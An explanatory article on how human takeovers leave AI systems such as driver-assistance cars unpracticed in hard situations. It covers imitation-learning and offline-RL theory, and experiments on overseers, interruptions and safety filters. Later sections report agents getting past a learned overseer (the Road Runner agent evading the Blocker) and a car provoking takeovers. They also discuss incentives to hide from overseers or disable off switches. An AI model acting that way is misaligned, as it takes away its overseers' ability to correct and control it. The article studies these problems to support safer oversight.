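# AI incompetence in situations where humans habitually take over control

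## What is the problem, and how does it come about?

An AI system that works under human supervision can stay incompetent in the situations where its supervisor habitually takes control. For example, a car may steer, brake and accelerate by itself while a person in the driver's seat watches the road. It drives well on ordinary motorway, but it once drifted towards a barrier at roadworks, where cones replace the painted lanes. Since then, the driver has taken the wheel at the first sign warning of roadworks. After five years, the car has passed through several hundred sets of roadworks but has driven itself through almost none of them. The manufacturer improves the software with recordings from thousands of such cars, and if most drivers have the same habit, the recordings contain very little of the software's own driving at roadworks. This does no harm as long as the driver keeps taking the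 wheel, but it becomes dangerous when the driver is looking at a phone, or when the manufacturer decides, because of the car's excellent record, that it can do without a driver.

Some drivers habitually take over from driver-assistance systems in particular situations. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 users of two Tesla systems, Autopilot and the more ambitious Full Self-Driving Beta. One driver knew that the car's map was wrong at a freeway corner, and would switch Autopilot off before the corner, steer round it by hand and switch Autopilot on again. Others turned the system off for tight exits, heavy traffic or missing lane paint, and obstacles such as construction also made drivers step in. The interviewees came from online Tesla communities and 91% were men, so the interviews show that the habit exists but are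 a poor guide to how common it is.

### How the gap keeps itself open

A state is a situation a system can be in, and the system's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network trained on data.

The problem starts in a state where the policy performs badly. After seeing a mistake or a near miss, the overseer steps in sooner the next time. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes overseers of self-driving cars as taking control when they predict that the system will perform badly, which can be well before any mistake. One Tesla driver, unsure how the car would turn left through a gap in oncoming traffic, explained, "sometimes I'm just not willing to find out".

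From then on the system seldom acts in that state, and it hardly ever reaches the states that follow. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 recordings of driver assistance switching off in ordinary use, from 364 drivers. In 2,031 of the analysed cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision (the seconds left before impact if both vehicles hold their speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before, presumably partly because braking takes a moment to work. Still, the shortest time to collision usually came while the human was in control, after the record of the system's own driving had ended.

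Meanwhile the system improves everywhere else, so its overall record improves too. That record can be misleading. Suppose a car passes 100 sets of roadworks in 10,000 miles. On the open road it makes ten serious mistakes over that distance, and only one after a year of software updates. At roadworks it would fail one time in five both before and after the updates, but the driver always takes over there. Recorded mistakes therefore fall from ten to one, although without the driver they would have fallen only from thirty to twenty-one.

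When a driver takes over, it remains unclear whether the car would have coped, so the driver does not learn whether the takeover was necessary. Nordhoff and De Winter note that some of their interviewees' interventions may have been unnecessary for this reason. A driver may therefore keep taking the wheel at a place that the software could already handle two updates ago. But one interviewee tried each new software version on the same stretches of road, gave up on a stretch if the car did something really bad there a few times, and tried again when the next version arrived. Drivers like that give the system some practice in its weak spots and find out when a weak spot has been fixed.

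### What the system fails to learn

How much the missing practice weakens a system's performance depends on how the system learns. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions and receives rewards for good outcomes and penalties for bad ones. In imitation learning, it copies the recorded actions of an expert. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) presents both as alternatives to writing out by hand what a robot should do from moment to moment, which engineers find extremely hard.

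Saunders and colleagues consider "model-free" reinforcement learners, which have no internal model of the world with which to predict consequences. Without prior knowledge, such a learner will avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and been penalized for it. An overseer who always intervenes in time prevents the accident but also keeps the learner from learning to avoid the action, unless the training procedure penalizes the learner for each intervention.

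A human takeover is also a demonstration, which a car can learn from through imitation learning. A driver who steers through roadworks shows the car how to handle a situation where it needs help. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) uses recorded human takeovers to train a driving system. The claim that years of takeovers teach a car little therefore holds only where the makers leave the recordings unused, or where the recordings lack what the car most needs.

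Recordings of humans taking over early often lack examples of how to recover from the AI's mistakes. A human who takes the wheel before roadworks enters them at a sensible speed and in the middle of the lane. Left to itself, the car might arrive a little too fast and half a metre to one side, and none of the recordings would show how to correct that. This is covariate shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. Small errors make it worse, since each one carries the car further from its training data. Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026), in *RoG-DAgger*, found this pattern in SimLingo, a camera-based driving model that had learned from an expert's recorded driving. Near-collisions were rare in the training data but frequent once the model itself drove in a simulator, and collisions accounted for roughly 80% of the routes it failed. They suggest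 that the model may have learned neither how to prevent a near-collision nor how to recover from a collision.

Takeover recordings can also include several seconds of the system's bad driving before the correction begins, because people misjudge when to intervene and react with a delay. A policy that copies the whole recording copies the bad driving too. *Improving While Deployed* deals with this by generating versions of the recordings in which the human correction starts earlier than it did.

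### Practice, evidence and reliance

A system can lack practice without its makers lacking evidence of how it performs, and vice versa. A manufacturer might train its software on a million simulated roadworks and produce a car that handles real ones well, but have no road data to prove it because drivers always take the wheel there. The reverse case is more dangerous, because a car that handles roadworks badly can still have a clean record if drivers take over, and the manufacturer may credit the car. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots and other machines that act in the physical world, warns that human takeovers can obscure a policy's failures unless the records distinguish human control from autonomous control. It recommends that developers store the action the policy proposed, the action the machine carried out, and whatever triggered the takeover. These records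 show what the policy was about to do, but not what would have happened if it had stayed in control.

Users come to depend on a human who may not be available to take over. Drivers are a less reliable safeguard than the record of takeovers suggests, because it includes only the times they acted. *Finding windows of opportunity* followed 14 people through their first month with Tesla's Autopilot and counted 16 times when the system locked a driver out after prolonged inattention. Remote staff can also receive more requests for help from vehicles than they can handle at once, as happened during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025.

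A trained policy can also come to depend on human takeovers. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) describes a simulated car that learned to drive with a human ready to intervene. The researchers normally trained it to minimize interventions. When they removed that objective, the car learned to provoke takeovers constantly, because the human's good driving raised its estimate of how well things were going. In tests without the human, it kept running off the road.

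### Takeovers, handovers and neighbouring terms

In a takeover, a human assumes control from the system or overrides its action. In a handover, the system starts the transfer by asking the human to act or by switching itself off. *TakeAD* (2025) describes the usual form in cars, a request to the driver when the vehicle meets an event beyond its abilities or beyond a preset safety threshold. Such a request shows that the system detected one of its own limits, whereas a takeover shows only that a human expected trouble or disliked what was happening. Handovers have varied causes, though. Tesla's systems also switched themselves off because snow covered the cameras or because the driver had exceeded the speed limit.

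A disengagement is the reported end of automated driving on a test vehicle, whether the driver or the system caused it, so a total count includes both takeovers and handovers. Nordhoff and De Winter use the word more loosely, for any time the automation in a private car is switched off. *Finding windows of opportunity* uses it to mean that the driver has stopped paying attention.

In remote assistance, a person at a distance gives a driverless vehicle advice or approval, but the vehicle still does the driving. This can leave a gap similar to the one left by human takeovers, because a vehicle that always requests approval at a certain kind of junction gets little practice in deciding alone there.

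The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that operators who mostly watch a machine lose the skills they need when it fails. The reverse happens when people habitually take over the difficult work, because the machine then gets no practice at it. Both problems can occur in the same car. If the driver takes over only at roadworks, the software never practises driving through them, and the driver gets out of practice at driving anywhere else.

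### Lack of practice, or just hard situations?

A simpler explanation for why a system fails where people usually take over is that those situations are hard. Drivers take the wheel at roadworks because temporary signs, contradictory lane markings and workers on foot make them confusing, and a system might do worse there than on an empty motorway however much it had practised. On this view, people take over because the situation is difficult, and their doing so adds little to the system's difficulty.

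Driverless cars do have trouble with roadworks. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, recalled its vehicles in June 2026 after several incidents. The Washington Times (2026) reported that its cars had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones around Phoenix once on April 11 and five times on April 19, and that seven of them drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay area on May 18. The recall covered up to 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter from the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the cars put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Such failures would be expected if roadworks are hard, but also if the system had too little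 practice at them, so the recall doesn't show which explanation is right.

More takeover records would not show whether the system fails from lack of practice or because the situations are difficult, since in ordinary use the difficult places and the places where people intervene are largely the same. An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would train several copies of one system on the same roads, with overseers who intervene often for some copies and rarely for others, and then test every copy without help in the situations where humans usually take over. If the copies with frequent intervention do worse, lack of practice is hurting performance. If all the copies do equally badly, difficulty is the better explanation. The test would be stronger if overseers also took control at some easy places picked at random, because difficulty could hardly explain later failures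 there.

The closest work to this experiment is by Zhong and colleagues, who let a driving model practise in a simulator and compared rules for when an automated expert should take control. One set of rules, adapted from earlier work, tended to trigger takeovers early and often. Their own rule triggered a takeover only when ordinary emergency braking would no longer avoid a crash but some other manoeuvre would. In later tests without the expert, the model trained with later takeovers completed 73.3% of its routes successfully, compared with 67.4% for the model trained with early takeovers, even though the early takeovers had produced about three times as many training samples. Giving the early-takeover version the same improved expert did not help. They hypothesize that premature takeovers kept the model away from the critical states where it could have learned the most.

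This somewhat supports the practice explanation, though the overseer was a program, the roads were simulated, and the better method differed from its rival in more than timing. It also doesn't mean that fewer interventions are always better. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* reports that the car learned less well when human overseers intervened rarely but for long stretches than when they intervened often, though some of those trials ran only once. This may be because the car gets control back soon after a brief correction and has to deal with the same road itself.

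## Why do takeovers leave gaps in what a system learns?

When people take over from a system, it misses practice both in the situations where they step in and in the situations its own actions would have led to. A few formulas let us count both losses.

### Who acts, and in which states

Suppose that time passes in short steps, and that at each step the car is in some state s and either the system or the human chooses an action a. The system's policy π picks that action with probability π(a|s), and the human's policy μ picks it with probability μ(a|s). If the human has control in state s with probability h(s), the car as a whole follows a mixture of the two, the executed policy b:

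b(a|s) = (1 − h(s)) π(a|s) + h(s) μ(a|s)

*Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula for a teacher program that guards a student program during training, where h is always 0 or 1. If human drivers take the wheel at 95% of roadworks, h(s) is 0.95 there, and the system's choice determines what the car does at only one roadworks in twenty.

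The state visitation d_b(s) is the average share of a trip's T steps that the car spends in state s under the executed policy:

d_b(s) = (1/T) × [Pr(s_1 = s) + Pr(s_2 = s) + … + Pr(s_T = s)]

Multiplying d_b(s) by the system's share of control, 1 − h(s), gives the own-control experience, d_b(s)(1 − h(s)). The visitation d_π(s) is defined like d_b(s), except that the system drives every step alone, so it describes the situations the system will have to handle without human help.

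As h(s) approaches 1 at roadworks, cars reach the roadworks as often as before, so d_b(s) barely changes, but the system's experience of driving there itself shrinks towards zero. At h(s) = 0.95, the fleet has to pass twenty sets of roadworks, on average, for the system to handle one, and at 0.999 it has to pass a thousand. b(a|s) also approaches μ(a|s), so the recordings lose any action that only the system would choose.

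Real takeovers depend on more than the current state. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar et al., 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks. The quality of the robot's action at a given moment was nearly the same whether or not people stepped in. People tended to take over after the robot's progress had stalled or reversed for a while, so *Q-OIL* models the probability of a takeover using the last several steps. If drivers behave similarly, the cases they leave to the system are probably the ones that were going well, and the 5% of roadworks that the system drives through may be the easiest 5%.

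### A worked example

Take 1,000,000 recorded trips, with a hard state, such as a confusing set of roadworks, on 1 trip in 1,000. Of the 1,000 trips that reach it, humans take over on 950 and the system handles 50. Suppose that the system's own handling leads to a dangerous downstream state 30% of the time, say with the car on the wrong side of the cones and a barrier ahead. Human handling leads there 1% of the time. The number of visits to the dangerous state in the recordings is then

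1,000 × (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 15 + 9.5 = 24.5

or about 25. If the system had driven alone, there would have been 300.

The system gets even less practice than those 25 visits suggest, because a human is likely to be in control by then. If humans are in control in 95% of the dangerous cases too, the system acts in only about one of the 25.

| | In the recordings | If the system drove alone |
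|---|---|---|
| Trips that reach the hard state | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hard states in which the system acts | 50 | 1,000 |
| Trips that reach the dangerous state | about 25 | 300 |
| Dangerous states in which the system acts | about 1 | 300 |

The system therefore gets a twentieth as much practice in the hard state as it would driving solo, and about 1/245 as much in the dangerous state. The 275 missing cases are dangers that people averted, and nobody would want them back on a real road. The system's 30% rate could come from lack of practice or from the difficulty of the roadworks, and we can't tell which from the counts.

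The loss multiplies when several such states occur in a row. If humans take over with 95% probability at each of three consecutive states, independently each time, the system keeps control through all three in only one of 8,000 encounters. A million trips contain 1,000 encounters, so the recordings would probably include no case of the system keeping control throughout.

Overall statistics can hide all of this. Xue and colleagues prove a limit on how far the recorded visitation can differ from the system's solo visitation. In the notation used here, it is

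‖d_b − d_π‖₁ ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × average of [h(s) × ‖μ(·|s) − π(·|s)‖₁]

The left side sums the differences over all states and lies between 0 and 2. The last factor measures how differently the human and the system act in a state, also from 0 to 2. The average covers the states in the recorded driving. The discount factor γ, just below 1, gives later steps less weight. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) applies the same kind of bound to a human and a car sharing control.

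Suppose γ is 0.99, one step in 1,000 is hard, and humans take over 95% of the hard steps and always act differently from the system. The bound is then 99 × 0.001 × 0.95 × 2, or about 0.19 out of a maximum of 2. By this measure the recorded driving is close to the system's own, even though a rare dangerous state might be twelve times as common when the system drives alone.

### Why the downstream gap is worse

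At the hard state, the system can at least copy the 950 people who took over. In the states that would have followed without a takeover, there is often nobody to copy, because early takeovers keep the car out of trouble. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) formalize this in *Expert Intervention Learning*. They treat the state where the expert intervenes as the end of the learner's episode, and they assign the states that follow to a separate distribution of states the expert visits after taking over.

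The missing downstream data also make it harder to learn what to do at the takeover state. In reinforcement learning, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. To judge whether staying in the left lane at roadworks is a mistake, the learner needs to know how bad it is to end up among the cones and how often a car gets out again. Without data on this, it can only guess the value of staying left, however many times it has seen humans move right.

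When a human takes over two seconds late, the system is left in control in these downstream states. Its inexperience is more dangerous there because it has less room and less time than it had at the takeover state.

The size of this second gap depends on when humans take over, because only late takeovers show how a human recovers from trouble the system's driving caused. Two fleets with the same takeover rate can therefore record very different amounts of recovery driving.

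### How copying errors compound

For systems that learn by copying, there is a well-known result on what happens when recordings cover only the expert's path. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that small copying errors can compound, so that the guarantee on a copy's performance worsens with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as follows. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost over T steps. If the copy chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε, averaged over the states the *expert* visits, then

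J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

A system trained to copy an expert has about an ε chance of making its first mistake at any given step. That mistake can take it into a situation the expert never encountered, where it has learned nothing, and in the worst case it then gets every remaining step wrong.

With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, which is 100 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, the bound on extra cost is 100. The worst case, calculated directly, is about half that. Roughly one trip in ten contains a mistake, and those trips go wrong for 500 steps on average, so the average cost is about 50 steps per trip. The other nine trips in ten are flawless, and the copy would be 99.99% accurate on a test that used only the expert's recorded states.

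The bound is much better if the copy has the same error rate ε on the states that *it* visits:

J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + uεT

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. It is small when the expert can soon correct the mistake, such as a slight drift within the lane. With u = 1, the extra cost in the example is at most 0.1 instead of 100. But a car that takes the wrong side of a concrete barrier may be unable to recover for the rest of the trip. In the worst case u is as large as T, and the second bound is no better than the first. An error rate of 0.0001 may also be harder to reach on the learner's own states, which are messier than the expert's.

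The second kind of guarantee requires the expert to say what to do in states that the learner's own driving produces, as in the training method DAgger. Ross and colleagues let the expert steer part of the time, but their proof requires the expert's average share of control to fall to zero as training goes on. Habitual takeovers don't meet that condition. The human's share may fall on the open road with every software update, while h(s) at roadworks stays near 1.

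*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that, with a different training objective, the copy's shortfall relative to the expert need grow only in proportion to T, rather than with T squared as in the older bound. The objective penalizes the model according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall, measured on a scale that does not depend on task length, did not grow when the task got longer. The theorem assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same state and that the model can represent the expert's policy exactly. It also assumes recordings of the expert performing whole tasks, whereas takeover recordings cover only parts of them.

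Foster and colleagues also found that asking the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches has no general advantage over plain copying when labelling is counted in whole trips. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, counted individual labelled states instead. They proved that asking the expert does better when mistakes are easy to recover from and each answer takes little more effort than an ordinary recorded step. On several of their four simulated robot tasks, it matched or beat plain copying with half as many labels.

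A less encouraging result applies to cars and robots, because steering angles and motor forces vary continuously. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, constructed control problems in which any smooth, deterministic copy of the expert makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. This happens even though small disturbances in these problems die out by themselves. In their simulation, sending no commands did better in the long run than any learned policy.

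Some policies escape this result, including ones that commit to several actions at a time. Plain copying also works if the expert's recorded driving varies enough to cover the area around the ideal path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) discusses both remedies. Careful drivers who all take over early and follow the same line through the cones produce data with little of this variation.

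### Three regimes of covariate shift

Whether errors compound depends on how well the system can copy the human and how often the human visits the states the system will get into. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses these two conditions to divide covariate shift into three regimes.

In the Easy regime, the learner's model can reproduce the expert's policy exactly, so with enough data its error rate goes to zero and errors don't compound.

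In the Goldilocks regime, the model can't reproduce the expert exactly, but the expert at least sometimes visits every state that the learner will reach. No state is more than C times as common in the learner's driving as in the expert's. A learner trained by plain copying then falls short of the expert's performance by at most uCεT or εT², whichever is smaller. Spencer and colleagues show that a learner with a good simulator can do better without questioning the expert again. Simulated runs show which states the learner gets into, and the expert's recordings of those states are then given more weight in training.

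In the Hard regime, the learner again cannot copy the expert exactly, and it reaches some states that the expert never visits, which makes C infinite. Unless the expert gives further help on the states the learner reaches, the learner cannot avoid a cost that grows with εT² in the worst case.

Real driving is unlikely to be an Easy case, because people respond to things that a car's sensors miss, such as a road worker's glance. A model can also learn the wrong cue. Spencer and colleagues give the example of a car learning to stop at yellow lights from human recordings. A driver who is braking at one moment is nearly always braking at the next, so a model can score well by repeating its previous action, but it then keeps braking once it has braked by mistake.

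The worked example shows how takeovers determine which of the other two regimes applies. Humans driving alone would reach the dangerous state 10 times in a million trips, and the system would reach it 300 times, so C is at least 30. If C is exactly 30, and ε, T and u are as before, the bound for plain copying is 3, which is tolerable. But people take over to keep visits to that state close to zero. If humans reached it less than a thousandth as often as the system would, uC would exceed 1,000, which is T, and the bound would return to 100.

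Heavy, early intervention therefore produces either the Hard regime or a Goldilocks regime in which C is so large that the guarantee is no better. Spencer and colleagues speculate that the Goldilocks regime is relatively common in real applications. That may be true of ordinary demonstrations, in which experts make some mistakes and correct them, but habitual takeovers are a less favourable case.

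### Actions that nobody has tried

A system that learns by reward instead of by copying faces a related limit when it has to learn from recordings alone, which is called offline reinforcement learning. Suppose two worlds differ only in what happens when a car passes to the left of a certain row of cones. In one world the car gets through, and in the other it hits a trench. If every recorded driver passed on the right, the recordings from the two worlds are identical. Any learning algorithm must then give the same answer about the left side in both worlds and be wrong in one of them, no matter how many such recordings it has.

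Theorists express this as a coverage condition. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, measure coverage by the concentrability coefficient, which for takeover recordings is

C_π = the largest value, over all states and actions, of d_π(s,a) / d_b(s,a)

where d(s,a) is how often action a occurs in state s. It differs from the C of the three regimes in that it counts actions as well as states, and compares the system with the whole of the recorded driving. In a standard guarantee that they derive, the error in estimating a policy's performance grows with the square root of C_π/n, where n is the number of recorded steps. In the worked example, if humans in the dangerous state never do what the system would do, the system's action there occurs about 1.2 times in the recordings and 300 times in its solo driving. C_π is then about 245, and matching the guarantee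 available from the system's own driving would take 245 times as much data. If h(s) were 1, the denominator would be zero and C_π infinite.

Steier concludes in the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that a learner cannot reliably improve when the coefficient is infinite, unless it can rely on further assumptions. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved a sharper version in 2021, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises. A finite coefficient for the best policy is enough to learn a nearly optimal policy from recordings, but with an infinite one, no algorithm can guarantee doing better than whoever produced the recordings.

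The condition that Rashidinejad and colleagues identified concerns the policy one wants to learn, which makes the result much less severe. If people handle roadworks well, the recordings cover good handling from start to finish, so a learner can aim for that without knowing what lies to the left of the cones. The learner runs into trouble when it strays from the human path or has to take control of a car that is already off it. The same limit applies to estimating from the recordings how well the system would drive alone.

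Coverage is hard to obtain, and it isn't always enough. Trying every action equally often in every state would satisfy even the strictest coverage condition, but *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory, notes that this would take an enormous amount of data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that a learner with good coverage can still need impractical amounts of data, even when its model can represent the correct values exactly.

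A model of the world can replace some of the missing data. A car can use the width of the gap and its own turning circle to predict what would happen if it drove to the left of the cones, even if no one has driven there. But the prediction is only as accurate as the model, and if the model was trained on takeover recordings, it is missing the same data.

### How far can similar states fill the gap?

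Real learners generalise, whereas the two-worlds example treats passing on the left as unrelated to anything else in the recordings. A neural network trained on recordings of cars squeezing past parked lorries and around fallen branches has some basis for judging a narrow gap between cones, even without recordings of that gap.

Jiang and Xie show how this can restore the guarantee. If the value of an action depends additively on a limited number of features, the recordings don't have to contain every state that the system would reach. They only have to vary in every feature that matters in those states, and the error can then stay bounded even when C_π is infinite.

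Suppose the danger at roadworks depends on how far the car is above a safe speed and how far it has strayed from the middle of the lane. The recordings contain some cars that were too fast and some that were off-centre, but none that were both. If the two dangers add up, the learner can work out how dangerous the missing combination is from the cases it has seen. But if an off-centre car has no time to steer back at high speed, the combination is much worse than the sum, and the learner could not discover this from the recordings. Takeovers tend to remove such combinations from the recordings, because a driver may tolerate one problem but take the wheel when there are two.

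A more flexible model could represent the combined effect, but it would still need examples to learn it from. Jiang and Xie also point out that flexibility can backfire. Their guarantee requires that when the learner updates its estimates from one step to the next, the results stay within the set of functions it can represent. A larger set can violate this requirement more.

On standard test tasks, models often generalise well enough from expert recordings. Spencer and colleagues trained models simply to copy an expert, using 25 recordings for each of seven simulated control tasks, and in nearly every case the copy performed within the expert's margin of error. On the hopping robot task, the expert scored 3,554 and the copy 3,258. They take this as a sign that the tasks are too easy, since the models could represent the expert almost perfectly and the compounding errors seen in real robots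 never appeared.

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that are simpler than the expert. These learners can represent how good each action is for the expert, but not necessarily the expert's full policy. If such a learner can ask the expert about states from its own driving, the amount of data it needs depends only on how complicated those action values are. If it has only recordings of the expert, the amount can, in the worst case, grow with the number of states or with the complexity of the expert's behaviour.

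They tested this by training networks of various sizes to imitate a larger one on simulated control tasks. Their method combined estimated values with questions to the expert. It beat both copying from recordings and learning values from recordings, by the widest margin when the learner was much smaller than the expert. A human driver is presumably far more complex than the network that copies them. If so, generalisation from takeover recordings will fill less of the gap on real roads than the standard test tasks suggest.

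## What does an agent learn when it is interrupted or corrected during training?

In a simulator, researchers can train an agent (a program that learns by acting) under an overseer, then remove the overseer and test the agent alone to find out what it has learned. Doing this with a real car and its driver would be unsafe.

### Blocking disasters in Atari games

Saunders and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning on three Atari games and treated one kind of event in each as a catastrophe. In Pong, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the ordinary game. In Space Invaders, it was the agent shooting its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, losing a life on the first level. For 4.5 hours, a human watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the human substituted a safe one and the agent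 received a penalty. They then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the human's decisions, and it oversaw the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Oversight prevented all of them in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, it reduced deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. An agent can score more in that game by dying at the right moment and replaying the easy first level. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited for its pursuer, a scene unlike the Blocker's training examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in those examples and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor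 of 20.

The human's working time depends on how often the agent tries something catastrophic. In Pong, the human needed 0.8 seconds per frame, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 frames, and the Blocker needed 120 examples:

0.8 s × 166 × 120 ≈ 4.4 hours

After some training, the agent attempted catastrophes only about once in 100,000 frames. If it had attempted them that rarely from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. Saunders and colleagues estimate that collection would take at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, where agents need perhaps 100 million frames to find all the ledges they can fall from. Examples of an agent's remaining mistakes therefore take longer to collect as the agent improves.

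### Forgetting a danger by avoiding it

The Blocker oversaw the agents throughout, so an absence of catastrophes doesn't show that the agents had learned to avoid them. Saunders and colleagues therefore counted attempted catastrophes. The trained Pong agent still attempted about 0.012 per episode, or roughly one every 80 episodes, despite a penalty for every earlier attempt.

Continued learning was apparently making the agent worse at avoiding the danger. When the researchers switched off further learning, the rate fell to 0.003. The agent also chose its actions partly at random, but making it always take its highest-rated action while it was still learning raised the rate to 0.079. With both changes, the attempts stopped. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

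Saunders and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, and cite a 2016 paper by Zachary Lipton and colleagues on deep reinforcement learning's "Sisyphean curse". A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so each adjustment for ordinary play can also change what the agent does near a danger. Penalties correct these changes while the agent still makes the mistake. Once it has learned to avoid the mistake, the penalties stop but the changes continue, until the agent makes the mistake again and has to relearn how bad it is.

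A comparison agent that received penalties but was free to carry out its catastrophic actions seemed to keep causing catastrophes in all three games, although the researchers tested for forgetting only in Pong. A car that once handled roadworks well could also lose that skill if drivers began taking over there and the manufacturer kept training the software on newer recordings. Keeping old examples in the training data is an obvious remedy. *FAITH* (2026), a method for training robots, does this for its safety filter, which keeps learning from stored examples of unsafe and nearly unsafe situations after the robot stops getting into them.

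### Which learners take the overseer into account?

An overseer also changes the apparent consequences of the agent's choices. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) proved that a common algorithm called Q-learning does not learn to prevent or seek interruptions, and that another, Sarsa, needs only a small change to achieve the same. Q-learning values an action as if the best available action will come next, while Sarsa uses the action that actually came next, even if an overseer chose it.

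*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this result from interruptions to any alteration of an agent's actions. The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. The paper adds a function P_A(a|π,s), the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π. When the alterations are human takeovers, this function gives the executed policy b from the previous section.

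A small example shows how different algorithms handle such alterations. A car comes to a fork where it can take a detour worth 6 points or drive through roadworks. At the roadworks it can hold its speed, which is worth 10 points, or slow down, which is worth 4. When the car chooses to hold its speed, an overcautious human makes it slow down nine times out of ten.

Q-learning values the road with roadworks at 10, the value of the best action there, so the car takes that road as if there were no human. Sarsa values it at what actually tends to follow:

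0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6

This is less than 6, so the car takes the detour. An algorithm that tries whole policies and keeps those with the highest total reward, such as an evolution strategy, also chooses the detour.

The car trained with Sarsa has learned to stay away from the place where people intervene, so it will get even less practice there. Langlois and Everitt call the incentive to avoid such places an adversarial state incentive, which could also lead an agent to hide from its overseer or disable its off switch. Algorithms that maximize total reward directly can also favour actions that slip past the overseer, as the Road Runner agent slipped past the Blocker. But Sarsa ignores the overseer too if its calculation uses the action that the policy *would* have taken next. Developers can therefore choose whether their agent will plan around its overseer, but an agent whose algorithm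 ignores alterations also won't learn to avoid damaging itself in ways that alter its later actions.

However, an agent that ignores the overseer still has no experience of the outcomes the overseer prevents. Suppose that holding speed at the roadworks would cause a crash with a reward of −100, and that the human always prevents it. A Q-learning agent would learn to slow down if its training data included the crash, but they never do. The standard proof that Q-learning converges to the right values assumes that every action is tried infinitely often in every state, and the human's interventions violate that assumption.

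An overseer can step in more and more often without breaking this condition, but only if the increase is slow enough. If the system keeps control on its t-th visit to a state with probability 1/t, independently each time, it will keep acting there forever, although on average it will act only about 14 times in the first million visits. If the probability is 1/t², it will act there fewer than twice on average, however many visits it makes. A constant 5% share of control satisfies the condition. But the proof concerns what the system learns eventually, and a car that drives itself through one in twenty roadworks may still be far from having learned this when its maker decides to remove the human driver.

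If the human always turns "hold speed" into "slow down", an algorithm that maximizes total reward directly can't learn which choice is better, because both earn 4 points. If the human fails to act once in 1,000 times, holding speed earns about 3.9 points on average, which is hard to distinguish from 4 when rewards vary from trip to trip. A one-point penalty for each takeover would lower the reward for holding speed to 3 even if the human never failed.

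### Training with a safety filter, then removing it

A safety filter is an automatic overseer that replaces a policy's dangerous actions with safe ones. It applies the same rule every time, and researchers can switch it off for a test. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained simulated agents to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. Their filter calculated how close each proposed movement would bring the agent to danger and replaced unsafe movements with the nearest safe ones. They then tested the agents in 1,000 random layouts.

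Agents trained with the filter but without penalties for being corrected reached the goal in 98.8% of layouts while the filter was on. When it was off, they succeeded in 38.7%, less than the 51.4% for agents that had never had a filter. For agents that were also penalized during training for unsafe proposals and for being corrected, removing the filter reduced success only from 99.0% to 92.7%.

The agents that did worse alone seem to have been hurt mainly by being corrected without penalty, like the car in the example whose human always slows it down. The car described earlier that learned to provoke takeovers when its training did not discourage them also fits this explanation. The difficulty of the task can't explain the differences, because all the agents had the same task. Lack of practice can't fully explain them either, because the filter prevented dangerous movements equally in both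 groups. The penalized agents had no more experience of carrying out those movements, yet they did far better alone.

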